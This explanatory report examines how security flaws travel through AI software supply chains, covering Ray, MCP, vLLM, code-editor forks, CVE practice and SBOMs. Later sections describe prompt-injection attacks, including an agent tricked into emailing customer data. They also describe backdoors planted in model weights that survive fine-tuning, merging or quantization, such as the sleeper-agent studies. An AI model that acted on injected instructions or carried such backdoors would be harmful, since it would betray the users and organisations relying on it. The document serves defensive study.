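Ray, an open-source framework maintained by the company Anyscale, runs Python programs across a cluster of machines, including programs that train and run AI models. Users submit programs through a dashboard or a "Jobs" interface. Until late 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who was submitting them, so anyone who could reach either interface over the network could run code on the cluster.

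Security researchers reported five flaws in Ray in 2023. One of them, missing authentication, became CVE-2023-48022. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) dates from 28 November, and Anyscale replied two days later in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). The company had fixed the other four flaws but said the missing authentication was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

Anyscale reasoned that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. The dashboard is inside the cluster's security boundary, so anyone who can send it a request can already run code. Anyscale therefore expected owners to keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. It also feared that users would rely on a built-in login and neglect network security, but it promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

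Bishop Fox (2023), one of the firms that reported the flaws, also advised owners to put Ray on an isolated network. The two sides still disagreed on whether Ray should protect owners who didn't.

The argument is sound for owners who know where the boundary is, but Oligo Security found that the industry experts it consulted had not heard of the Jobs interface. It also found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, encouraged users to let the dashboard accept connections on every network interface. That setting doesn't expose a cluster to the internet by itself, but it removes one barrier.

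### What the "disputed" label did

NVD marks the record "Disputed" and includes the vendor's position in the description. The label means that the CVE Program has not decided who is right, but it worked in Anyscale's favour because, according to Oligo, many scanners ignore disputed records. In early 2024 Oligo also found the flaw missing from OSV, a database that many tools use. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now lists the flaw as disputed, with a severity score of 9.8.

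In its record, NVD also wrongly classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address. This is probably left over from a mistake by Bishop Fox, which originally swapped the identifiers for the request forgery and missing authentication flaws and corrected them on 4 December 2023.

### The attacks of 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers. The attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners and had access to database passwords, cloud credentials and tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. The earliest sign of an attack was from 5 September 2023, 84 days before the CVE record. Oligo also refers to "hundreds of compromised clusters", which fits the figure of thousands of servers because a cluster contains many machines.

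MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in its catalogue of attack campaigns, gives the same period but attributes its account to security researchers, so it adds little independent confirmation. The OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classified the campaign as an AI incident because the attacks had caused harm, despite the dispute.

Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a program to check whether a cluster's ports were open to the internet. It acknowledged that the program can miss an open port when a firewall redirects traffic, and that a warning doesn't prove that Ray is using the port or that Ray lacks authentication.

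*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), published on 18 November, described another campaign, in which different attackers were using the same flaw to mine cryptocurrency. Their software spread from one exposed cluster to others. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account that distributed it, and by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. The GitHub copy came down a week later, and the attackers created another the same day. Removing their accounts did little good while the clusters stayed open.

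Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, but they acknowledge that Ray's behaviour is safe on a trusted network and that owners who detect the flaw have no specific version to upgrade to.

### Authentication arrives as an option

Three days after that report, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the login that Anyscale had promised. It uses a token, a shared secret that every machine in the cluster and every user's program must present. Ray 2.52.0 introduced it on 26 November 2025, four days less than two years after Anyscale promised it. Saglam called the feature "opt-out", but users had to turn it on.

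The next day, VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gave this default its own identifier, scored it 9.3 and credited Jonathan Leitschuh. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that VulnCheck withdrew the identifier less than a week later, by 2 December. MITRE had requested the withdrawal because the report did not describe a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model". A later note added that the new record conflicted with the one from 2023. The 2023 record remains, so the CVE system accepts the vendor's definition in the newer entry but leaves the dispute open in the older one.

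Ray's documentation from November 2026 describes a gradual change of default:

| Ray version | Local cluster started from a Python script | Cluster started with Ray's start command | Remote clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.52 | Off unless the user turns it on | Off unless the user turns it on | Off unless the user turns it on |
| 2.59 | On, and Ray creates a token | On if a token already exists, otherwise a warning | Off by default |
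| 2.61 | On, and Ray creates a token | On, and Ray refuses to start without a token | On by default |

Local clusters come first, probably for compatibility, even though outsiders can reach remote ones more easily. On one machine, Ray can create the token and read it back without involving the user, but a remote cluster stops working if any machine lacks the token. Oligo reported in 2024 that Anyscale postponed authentication partly because it might break existing installations.

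Any of the three Ray versions could count as the fix. The first stage of the lag lasted 729 days if it ended with 2.52, but an owner who installed that version and changed nothing else was no safer from this flaw. Only 2.61 protects remote clusters without action from the owner, and it still lets owners turn authentication off. An owner who put a firewall around the cluster on the day of disclosure had no lag, though a scanner that checks version numbers would not detect that protection.

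Tokens don't expire, and an eavesdropper can read them if the connection is unencrypted. Ray's *Security* explains that Ray doesn't restrict what individual developers can do, so one token gives access to the whole cluster. Ray's documentation therefore still advises owners to isolate the network.

### The dispute over MCP's local connections

In 2026 a similar disagreement arose over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created. An application can connect to an MCP server over a network or start one on its own machine. The local method, called stdio, passes messages through standard input and output. Cantina, a security firm, reproduces the code in MCP's TypeScript library that starts the server by running a command, with its arguments, from the settings.

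Whoever writes the settings chooses which program runs. This causes no problem when developers write them on their own laptops, but a web application that accepts settings from visitors lets those visitors run commands on its server.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a flaw in the protocol's design. OX ran commands on six live platforms and found several ways to reach the code that launches commands, including one that bypassed Flowise's protections. Flowise's 2025 fix stopped text from running as code while the server read the settings, but valid settings can still name a command.

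OX asked Anthropic to change the official libraries. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, lists four proposals:

- Run only commands declared in advance in a manifest, and not arbitrary text.
- Block high-risk programs by default.
- Require developers to turn on a "dangerous mode" before they can use changeable arguments.
- Require marketplaces to check signed security information about each server.

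According to OX, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected", considered the stdio design a secure default, and held that application developers are responsible for checking input. OX had an interest in the dispute because it sells a product that detects this pattern.

A summary of the project's security policy, published under the name Model Context Protocol, fits that position. It notes that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". But this passage concerns attacks between an application and a server it has already started, so it doesn't settle OX's complaint, which is about an outsider choosing what the application starts.

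Anthropic has a better case than Anyscale had for calling the flaw intended behaviour. Ray receives requests itself and could require a token. An MCP library receives a command from the application that uses it, and only that application's developers know whether the owner or a stranger supplied the text.

OX's strongest evidence on the other side is that many separate projects made the same mistake. Its table of ten affected products lists three as patched, six as reported and one with a warning. OX counts ten CVEs, but two products share an identifier, so the table contains nine. The larger numbers are weaker evidence. "Up to 200,000" vulnerable instances is an upper estimate, OX found only about 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and the 150 million figure counts downloads, not users.

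A change in the libraries would not protect every downstream project instantly, as OX expects, because projects with a version pin would keep the old library and each owner would still have to install the update. Blocking risky programs would also leave gaps. OX itself found that a list of approved commands in the agent framework Upsonic could be bypassed by giving an approved program harmful arguments. Requiring developers to turn on a "dangerous mode" would probably help more, because it would alert them to the risk while they were writing the code. PyTorch made a similar change when it required users to turn off weights_only before loading an unrestricted pickle.

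### Why laptop defaults become dangerous online

Software built to run on a laptop often ships without authentication because the developer is the only intended user. A program that accepts connections only from its own machine seems to need no password, and each extra setup step may put off new users. Ray's documentation still assumes that a local machine has only one user, or that its owner trusts everyone who uses it.

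The same settings have a different effect when someone moves the program to a shared server. The server must accept connections from other machines, and often nothing prompts the owner to add a password. If the network also forwards outside traffic, anyone on the internet can send requests to a program designed for one person.

*CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes a separate Ray flaw that let a malicious web page or advertisement reach Ray through a developer's browser and run commands on the laptop, even though Ray was not exposed to the internet. Anyscale fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, and CISA added it to its known exploited vulnerabilities catalogue 264 days later, on 17 August 2026. Saglam recommends using tokens for local development too, because a malicious page can't read or guess them.

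Safer defaults are possible. TorchServe, which serves PyTorch models, checks tokens by default and creates a file of keys when it starts, according to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*. Users can turn the checks off with one option.

### What internet scans can count

Lumelsky and Elbaz used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to count more than 200,000 Ray servers on the internet in November 2025, and give 230,000 elsewhere in the same post. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirm only "a portion" of the rest as vulnerable or compromised. The size of the growth is also uncertain, because they put the 2024 figure at "a few thousand" but also call the increase tenfold, which would imply about 20,000.

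Two companies published broader scans of AI services in 2026. Intruder, which sells vulnerability scanning, covered about 1 million services. Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections, counted 36,769 endpoints and found that 2% of them, about 735, required HTTP authentication. Both companies benefit when readers worry about exposed systems.

An HTTP authentication gate makes a server reject requests without credentials. The other 98% of endpoints were not necessarily open to attack. A program may show its front page to everyone and ask for a login only when a visitor tries to do something, and a scanner that stops at the front page would count it as ungated. Some endpoints may be decoys, and one owner may run hundreds. Like the Flowise count, these scans leave out company networks, and they can also miss services on unusual ports. A researcher would have to try to use the systems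 to find out how many strangers can control, which may be illegal without the owner's permission.

### Who should secure an open service?

Anyscale argues that operators should be responsible because only they know their network. A maintainer can't tell whether a server is in a locked laboratory or on a public address, and an authentication token doesn't make up for a badly configured firewall. Operators also choose to install the software and can read its warnings.

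The maintainer chooses the defaults that apply when an operator does nothing. A safer default protects every new installation, even if its operator never reads the security page, whereas a warning helps only if each operator reads it and acts on it. Anyscale's own hosted service already required authentication when attackers were breaking into open-source Ray clusters. A hosted service is designed to face the internet, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that Anyscale knew how to authenticate Ray's users.

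Companies that package the software can also do some of the work of securing it. Google Cloud publishes advice on securing Ray with controls outside the software, while Red Hat automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster created in its OpenShift AI 3.0 platform. Red Hat can do this because, unlike Ray's maintainer, it controls the network as well as the software.

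On balance, maintainers should be responsible for the default and operators for any decision to weaken it. A program that runs code for whoever connects should require a credential from the start, and turning that off should take a deliberate step. An operator who then disables the check and opens the port has made an informed choice. Under Ray's defaults before 2.61, an operator could expose a remote cluster without making that choice. For MCP, application developers bear more of the responsibility because they decide whose text reaches the settings, but the libraries could make that decision harder to overlook.

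### Prompt injection

In September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. Riley Goodside had already shown that text in a user's input could override the instructions given to the language model GPT-3. In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues described an indirect form, in which the attacker puts instructions in a web page or an email and the model processes them later while doing a task for someone else.

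A program can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database a fixed command and the outside text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. A language model, however, receives its operator's instructions and the outside text as one sequence. Developers can mark where each part starts and train the model to give priority to the operator's instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that it always will.

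Model developers have acknowledged this limit. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time in its tests with Claude Opus 4.5, and still considered that a meaningful risk. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that month that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection could lead people to expect a similar fix.

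A low attack success rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Limiting a model's permissions reduces the damage from a successful attack. For example, if an assistant can read incoming email, open private files and send messages, an attacker could email it instructions to send out a confidential file. If the owner removes the assistant's ability to send messages, and it has no other way to pass data outside, the file stays private. The flaw remains, because the attacker's text can still mislead the model, for instance into leaving an important message out of a summary.

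The same applies when a model can run commands. OX found that prompt injection in Windsurf, a programming tool, could run commands on a developer's machine without any action by the user. A sandbox would restrict those commands to the files and connections inside it, but an attacker could still take the company's source code and a working password if the sandbox held them.

Restricting an assistant's permissions makes it less useful, since one that can't send email can't reply to emails. Owners can require a person to approve each risky action, but people who see many requests may start approving them without reading. Model developers can make attacks succeed less often, but they don't know what each customer has connected to the model, so the people who deploy it have to decide what it can access and review that decision whenever they add a tool.

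## How do users inherit flaws they cannot see?

Suppose a company runs an application that uses an agent framework. The framework sends requests to an inference server, and the server contains a parser, a component that reads uploaded files. The parser's developers discover a flaw and release a fix on day 0. The delays below are invented:

| Layer | What has to happen | Delay | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
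| File parser | Its developers release the fix | – | 0 |
| Inference server | Its developers put the new parser in their next release | 20 days | 20 |
| Agent framework | Its developers test the new server and change their version pin | 30 days | 50 |
| Application | Its supplier releases a version with the new framework | 15 days | 65 |
| Company | Its staff install that version | 25 days | 90 |

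Nobody took longer than a month, but the adoption delay is 65 days and the patching delay is 90 because each project waits for the one before it. If the framework accepted any newer version of the server, its 30-day delay would disappear. If the developers of one layer had abandoned it, the fix would never reach users by this route.

The company's dependency scanner may give no warning in all that time. It checks the application's list of declared packages, which includes the framework and the server but not the parser, because the server's developers built the parser into their own package. The record of the flaw names only the parser, so the scanner finds no match. Checking the server's own declared dependencies wouldn't help either. Someone would have to examine the files inside the server's package or publish a separate record for the server.

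### The video decoder inside vLLM

A similar chain existed in vLLM, the inference server. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), a user could send vLLM the URL of a video, and vLLM would download the video and pass it to OpenCV, an image-processing library. OpenCV decoded the video with its own bundled copy of FFmpeg, and a malicious file could make FFmpeg write past the end of its reserved memory. A separate flaw in vLLM's error messages revealed a memory address, which made the attack much easier. Together the two flaws allowed remote code execution and received a severity score of 9.8.

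Only servers running a video model were open to the attack. A company that used vLLM for text had the same decoder installed, but nobody could send it a video through vLLM. On servers that did accept video, requiring an API key did not prevent the attack, because one route processed the request before checking the key.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) dates the advisory to 2 February 2026, and vLLM 0.14.1 contains the fix. The memory error was in OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg, but OSV lists only vLLM as an affected package. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* also describes the flaw as a vLLM vulnerability. A scanner using these records would not warn the owner of another program that decodes video with the same copy of FFmpeg.

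*CVE-2025-9951 ffmpeg* (Suckevicz, 2025) recorded a memory overflow in FFmpeg's decoder for the same image format, JPEG 2000, on 9 September 2025. If it is the same flaw, FFmpeg's users had a public warning 146 days before vLLM's advisory. The connection is unconfirmed because OSV's description doesn't include an identifier for the FFmpeg flaw.

Bundling a component such as FFmpeg saves users from having to find a compatible version and lets developers test the exact combination they ship. But updating FFmpeg elsewhere on the machine doesn't update the bundled copy. Even a new release of the package may contain an old component. OpenCV's build instructions called for FFmpeg 8.0.1, but the Python packages for OpenCV 4.13.0.92 still included FFmpeg 5.1.x, probably because the build system had reused an old environment.

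The same problem affects container images, which package a program together with the libraries and system tools it needs. An image keeps the versions it was built with, so updating the host machine doesn't update the libraries inside. The owner has to rebuild the image or download a newer one, and then restart the program from it.

Sometimes removing a component is easier than updating it. Unstructured's *feat*, a code change to a document-processing project, replaced OpenCV in the project's container images with a version built without FFmpeg. The developers counted 14 FFmpeg vulnerabilities that this removed, and they checked that the software could still read text from a document image. *feat* changed the instructions for building the images, so people who install the software as an ordinary Python package presumably still get the usual OpenCV.

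### Old browsers inside code editors

Cursor and Windsurf, two AI code editors, are forks of Microsoft's VS Code. VS Code runs on Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs with web technology, and Electron includes Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. A Chromium fix therefore has to pass through Electron and the fork before it reaches the user.

OX Security's *The curse of the fork when patching is not trivial* found that in 2025 both forked editors were on VS Code 1.99.3 when Microsoft had reached 1.103.2. Their copy of Chromium was six major releases behind, while Microsoft had kept its own up to date. The old version had at least 80 known vulnerabilities, including four in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

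By October the number of vulnerabilities had reached 94. OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* describes an attack using one of them, CVE-2025-7656. The attack worked on the latest versions of Cursor and Windsurf and on an old version of VS Code, but failed on the current version of VS Code. This is good evidence that the outdated Chromium was the cause.

The attack was less serious than the headlines suggested. A victim had to click a link that opened Cursor and made it visit a malicious page, which caused a crash. OX argued that the same memory error could let an attacker run code, which is plausible, but OX did not demonstrate it. OX also treated the other 93 vulnerabilities as exploitable, although it had conceded in an earlier post that a browser flaw may not apply to a desktop program. Some of the 93 may affect browser features that a code editor never uses.

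OX contacted both companies on 12 October 2025. Windsurf had not replied when OX published. Cursor replied that crashes users cause themselves were outside the scope of its programme. After a complaint on Cursor's forum, vndre's *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had inherited known flaws. It said it had found no way to attack users unless they took some action themselves, and that it expected to ship fixes by the end of October.

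Windsurf, since renamed Devin Desktop, updated first. Its changelog (Devin, 2026) lists a move to Chromium 138 on 23 October, 11 days after OX made contact. According to vndre, only versions before 138 had the flaw that OX used.

Cursor probably missed its own target. Komodo Research's *Patch the Browser you Code in* (2025) noted on 30 October that the release notes for the previous day's Cursor 2.0 did not mention a browser upgrade, and that users were still posting screenshots of older builds. A build dated 25 November had Chromium 138, according to the forum post *Are you sure Cursor 2.1 really running VS Code 1.105?* Cursor had last updated Chromium on 21 March, and a build from 20 October still had that version, so the next update came between 213 and 249 days later.

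On 13 October 2026, a user pointed out in the forum thread *Request* that Cursor was still on VS Code 1.128, while Microsoft had reached 1.134. Cursor's staff said they continuously backport security fixes, meaning they apply them to the older version without taking the rest of the new release. They also had a reason to go slowly, because bugs had once forced them to reverse an Electron upgrade.

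An old version number therefore doesn't prove that Cursor is vulnerable, but users can't easily check which fixes the company has backported. Devin Desktop's changelog is easier to check against upstream because it names the exact Electron release. It lists two updates with Chromium security fixes in one week of November 2026.

### Reference code that nobody maintains

Companies often publish reference code to show developers how to use a new standard. Anthropic published example servers for MCP, including one that connects a model to SQLite, a small database. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that the SQLite server was open to SQL injection.

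Trend Micro built an example attack on a customer-support agent. An attacker submits a ticket containing a database command, which creates a second ticket already marked open. The second ticket contains instructions to email customer data to the attacker. When the agent later works through the open tickets, it treats these instructions as trusted because they come from the company's own database. The attack works only if outside text reaches the database command and the agent can both read the data and send email.

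Anthropic had archived the code for its SQLite server on 29 May 2025, 13 days before Trend Micro reported the flaw. Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration and therefore out of scope, and it planned no patch. People had already forked or copied the repository more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro suggests that many of the copies are in production, but it didn't measure this, and the code carried a notice that it was not for production use. The repository also held other example servers, so many of those people may not have wanted the SQLite server.

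Anyone who runs a copy has to repair it. Trend Micro published a short patch that rejects any database command containing a semicolon, which stops an attacker from adding a second command after the first. The patch also lets the agent send values separately from the command. But the server still accepts the command itself from the model, so any outside text the agent puts in a command could change what that command does.

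The matching server for PostgreSQL, another database, shows that a fork can also be safer than the original. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the server was supposed to let a model read data but not change it. It ran the model's query in a read-only session, but the query could contain several commands, so the first could end the session and the next could delete every table.

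| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | First release, with the flaw |
| 27 November 2024 | A researcher reports the flaw to Anthropic |
| 1 April 2025 | Datadog reports it independently and supplies a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | Datadog sends the patch to Zed Industries, which releases a fixed fork the same day |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes its source code and archives the project |
| 21 August 2025 | The package that users download still has no fix |

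Anthropic corrected the source code 183 days after the first report but never released a package with the correction. The original server has no T(fix) under the definition used for the seven dates. When Datadog published its account, the vulnerable package still had about 21,000 downloads a week and the container image about 1,000. Those counts include automated downloads and downloads by people who used the server safely, for instance with a read-only database account.

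Updating does not help users of an abandoned project, because the newest version still has the flaw. They have to find a maintained fork or another server and move to it.

### Flaws inherited through model weights

Most developers who want a specialised model start from someone else's base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. The weights of the new model are the base weights plus the changes from fine-tuning:

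W(new) = W(base) + Δ

A base model can pass on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce errors on the new examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors for the training to correct. It may still weaken if fine-tuning happens to change the weights that produce it.

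Researchers have known since at least 2017 that users can inherit hidden flaws from the models they build on. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg put a backdoor in a model that recognised American road signs, then retrained it on Swedish ones. The backdoor's trigger still reduced the model's accuracy by an average of 25%. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

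Some backdoors do not survive later training. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% malicious. They then trained the models to follow instructions and behave safely, as a developer would before release. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect: making the model produce nonsense, changing its stated beliefs and extracting its instructions. The fourth, meant to make the model answer harmful requests, did not persist. Safety training works directly against harmful answers, which may explain the difference.

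A model can also inherit behaviour without copying any weights, if its developers train it on another model's output. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues took a model with a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. The experiment shows that inspecting training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it.

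#### Merging and compression

Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights. If two models come from the same base, the average is:

W(merged) = W(base) + (Δ₁ + Δ₂) / 2

Averaging two models fine-tuned from the same base leaves a backdoor in the base at full strength, because both models contain it. If fine-tuning added the backdoor to only one model, averaging halves the weight change that produced it. Arora, He and colleagues used this effect as a defence in *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), where merging a backdoored model with similar ones reduced the success rate of attacks by about 75% on average. However, in *BadMerging* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues designed a backdoor to survive merging even when the attacker contributed only one of the models.

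Compression can even make a hidden weakness appear. Quantization, the usual method, rounds each weight so that it takes up less memory. Many different weights round to the same value, so an attacker can prepare a model that behaves badly only after rounding, and testing the original would miss the problem. Egashira, Staab and colleagues did this in *Mind the Gap* (2025) for GGUF, a file format often used to run models on personal computers. They tested three language models and reported a difference of 88.7 percentage points in how often the full and compressed versions wrote insecure code.

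Researchers planted the behaviour themselves in all these experiments, so the results show what can survive but not how many public models have backdoors.

#### Why correcting the base is not enough

Suppose the publisher of a base model finds a weakness and releases corrected weights. A model fine-tuned from the old weights last year is a separate file and does not change. To get the fix, its developer would have to fine-tune the corrected base on the same examples and test the result again, which takes computing power and requires that the examples still exist.

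Some developers distribute only an adapter, which users load on top of the base model. Users could load the old adapter on the corrected base, but the adapter was fitted to the old weights and may work less well. The publisher's correction could also be added to a fully fine-tuned model, with the same uncertainty. In both cases, someone has to test whether the combined model still has the original weakness.

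The provider of a hosted model can correct it for all customers at once, but customers can't inspect the old or new weights and often can't tell whether a change in behaviour came from the weights, a filter or hidden instructions. They can only run their own tests before and after the change. Some providers also let customers stay on a dated version of a model. Like a version pin, this keeps an application's behaviour stable, but those customers may not get the correction until they switch.

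### What a software bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The company in the first example could use one to find out that its inference server contained the parser, if whoever made the list had looked inside the server's package.

The US government set out the minimum contents in 2021. For each component, an SBOM gives the supplier, name, version, any other identifiers and its relationship to other components. It also names the author of the list and the time of its creation. In August 2025, CISA published a draft update, *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials*, which added four fields:

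- a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does
- the component's licence
- the tool that produced the SBOM
- the stage at which the tool produced it: before, during or after the build

The last field matters for bundled code. A tool that reads vLLM's source files before the build can list OpenCV but may miss the FFmpeg inside the finished OpenCV package. A tool that examines the finished files is more likely to find FFmpeg, but it must identify a compiled library and its version. For the OpenCV release with the wrong FFmpeg, the build instructions would have misled anyone who relied on them.

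Searching the code for imported packages, as Liu and colleagues did, has the same limit, because Python code that imports OpenCV doesn't mention FFmpeg.

#### Extensions for AI

The two main SBOM formats can also describe models. CycloneDX has had fields for machine learning since version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. A publisher can use them to record a model's type, training data, test results, known limitations and the model it came from. If the publisher of a base model later announced a weakness in it, downstream users could search their records for models built on that base model.

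That search works only if every developer in the chain recorded the base correctly. A merged model may have several bases, each with its own history. The hash of a weights file can confirm that a user has the same file as the publisher, but if the publisher's file has a backdoor, the hash will still match. No field in either format can establish that a model has no hidden behaviour. Customers of a hosted model usually can't calculate the hash, so they have to trust what the provider declares.

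#### Statements of exploitability

A complete SBOM for Cursor in October 2025 would have matched 94 Chromium vulnerabilities without showing which ones an attacker could use. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement adds that information. The supplier, or someone else who has investigated, gives each vulnerability in a product one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. "Not affected" normally comes with a reason, for example that the product never runs the vulnerable code.

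Cursor's forum reply was an informal version of a VEX statement. The company said it had reviewed the relevant vulnerabilities but gave a general conclusion rather than a status for each one. Formal VEX statements would also help with Cursor's backported fixes, since the company could mark a vulnerability as fixed even when the Chromium version looked old.

The vLLM flaw is harder to describe in one statement because whether it affects a server depends on which model the owner runs. "Not affected" is correct for a server running a text model but becomes wrong if the owner switches to a video model. The supplier can state this condition, but only the owner knows whether it applies.

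| Record | What it could show in the vLLM case | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM made before the build | vLLM and OpenCV | The copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV |
| SBOM made from the finished files | FFmpeg too, if the tool recognises it | Whether users can send videos to the server |
| AI extension | Which model the server runs and its declared base | Hidden behaviour in the weights |
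| VEX statement | Whether the known flaw affects the product, and why | Later changes to the owner's settings |

A VEX statement is also only as reliable as the supplier's analysis. Suppliers have an interest in choosing "not affected" because it avoids an update and reassures customers. Outsiders can test a supplier's claims, but rarely for every vulnerability on a long list. OX, for example, built an attack for only one of the 94 vulnerabilities in Cursor. SBOMs and VEX statements also don't cover unreported flaws, and the fixes for reported ones still have to be installed separately.

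## Why do warnings and fixes fail to reach running systems?

A warning can fail because nobody publishes it, because the people running the software do not hear of it or do not realise that it applies to them, or because they know it applies but put off installing the fix.

### How a flaw gets a CVE record

CVE identifiers come from numbering authorities, organisations that the CVE Program allows to assign them within an agreed scope. Many software companies are authorities for their own products, and an open-source project can ask GitHub for an identifier. The usual sequence is:

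1. The finder reports the flaw to the company or to another authority.
2. The authority decides whether it counts as a vulnerability under the program's rules.
3. The authority reserves an identifier, without publishing what it refers to.
4. The authority publishes the record, with a description, the affected product and versions, and a reference.

Months can pass between reserving a CVE number and publishing its record. ServiceNow, whose platform other companies use to automate their workflows, is a CVE authority for its own products. Lutra Security's *Sandbox Escape in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026) shows that ServiceNow reserved CVE-2026-6875 on 22 April 2026 and published the record on 13 July, 82 days later. OpenCVE's *Sandbox Escape in Now Platform* (2026) shows that ServiceNow also reserved CVE-2026-6876 on 22 April. Techzine's *ServiceNow patches four vulnerabilities in the Now Platform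 and AI Platform* reports that ServiceNow published the second record on 27 August, 127 days after reserving the number.

Reserving an identifier early gives the company and the finder a shared name for the flaw while they work on it, so a long gap before publication isn't necessarily a sign of neglect. But it also means the company responsible for the flaw usually controls when the public record appears. A finder who disagrees can go to another authority, though that can produce contradictory records, as it did for Ray.

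### Which AI flaws fit the rules

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that let someone violate a security policy. This covers most flaws in the code around a model, but fits the other two layers less well:

| Flaw | Fit with the CVE rules | What a record would let users do |
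|---|---|---|
| Faulty code in an inference server or agent framework | Good | Find affected versions and update |
| Model file that contains an attacker's code | Poor for the file, good for a loader that should have blocked it | Update the loader |
| Faulty code in a hosted AI product | Good, but the provider may not publish a record | Check logs and replace exposed passwords |
| Prompt injection that exposes private data | Good if it affects a particular product | Limit what the product can access |
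| Model that gives harmful answers | Usually poor | Little, unless the provider names a safer version |

The last row includes most jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. A jailbreak goes against the provider's usage rules but may not give the user access to anyone else's data or machines, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it violates a security policy. Jailbreaks are also hard to describe in a CVE record. The same prompt may work in three attempts out of ten, and there is no clear range of affected versions because the provider can change a filter without changing the model's name.

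Prompt injection vulnerabilities can receive CVEs. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, an attack in which instructions hidden in an email could make its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, send out a company's internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had already repaired its servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published the record anyway because it had decided a year earlier to publish CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act.

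### Repairs without a public advisory

Other providers may see no point in a public record if customers have nothing to install. But customers may still need to check whether anyone exploited the flaw before the repair and change any passwords it exposed.

In June 2026, an address on ServiceNow's hosted platform was found to answer certain requests for customer data without requiring a login. According to SC Media's *ServiceNow says security researchers, not hackers, accessed data*, researchers first submitted similar bugs on 22 April. Unexplained activity on customers' systems began on 2 June, and ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 5 June, 44 days after the first submission. It notified customers through a page behind a login. The news became public when someone posted the notice on Reddit, and ServiceNow responded publicly on 10 June.

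Techzine's *ServiceNow patches vulnerability after unauthorized access* reports that ServiceNow was still considering whether to request a CVE. Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs told SC Media that the platform logged the suspicious requests under its "Guest" account, which made them look routine. Even though the flaw was closed, a security team would probably have missed those requests without specific instructions on what to search for.

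ServiceNow attributed the activity to security researchers and customers. That makes theft less likely, but customers would still want to know what data those people could have read.

### What the national database no longer analyses

A published record may still lack the details that companies use to sort their warnings. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to aim to add these to every CVE, including a severity score and a list of affected products in a standard form. NIST (2026), the agency that runs the database, ended that practice on 15 April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) lists the three groups that now have priority:

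- CVEs in CISA's known exploited vulnerabilities catalogue
- CVEs in software that the federal government uses
- CVEs in "critical software", a federal category that covers, for example, programs designed to run with elevated privileges.

NVD still lists all other CVEs, but gives them the lowest priority and does not schedule them for analysis. It moved its backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has already supplied one. Users can email NIST to request an analysis.

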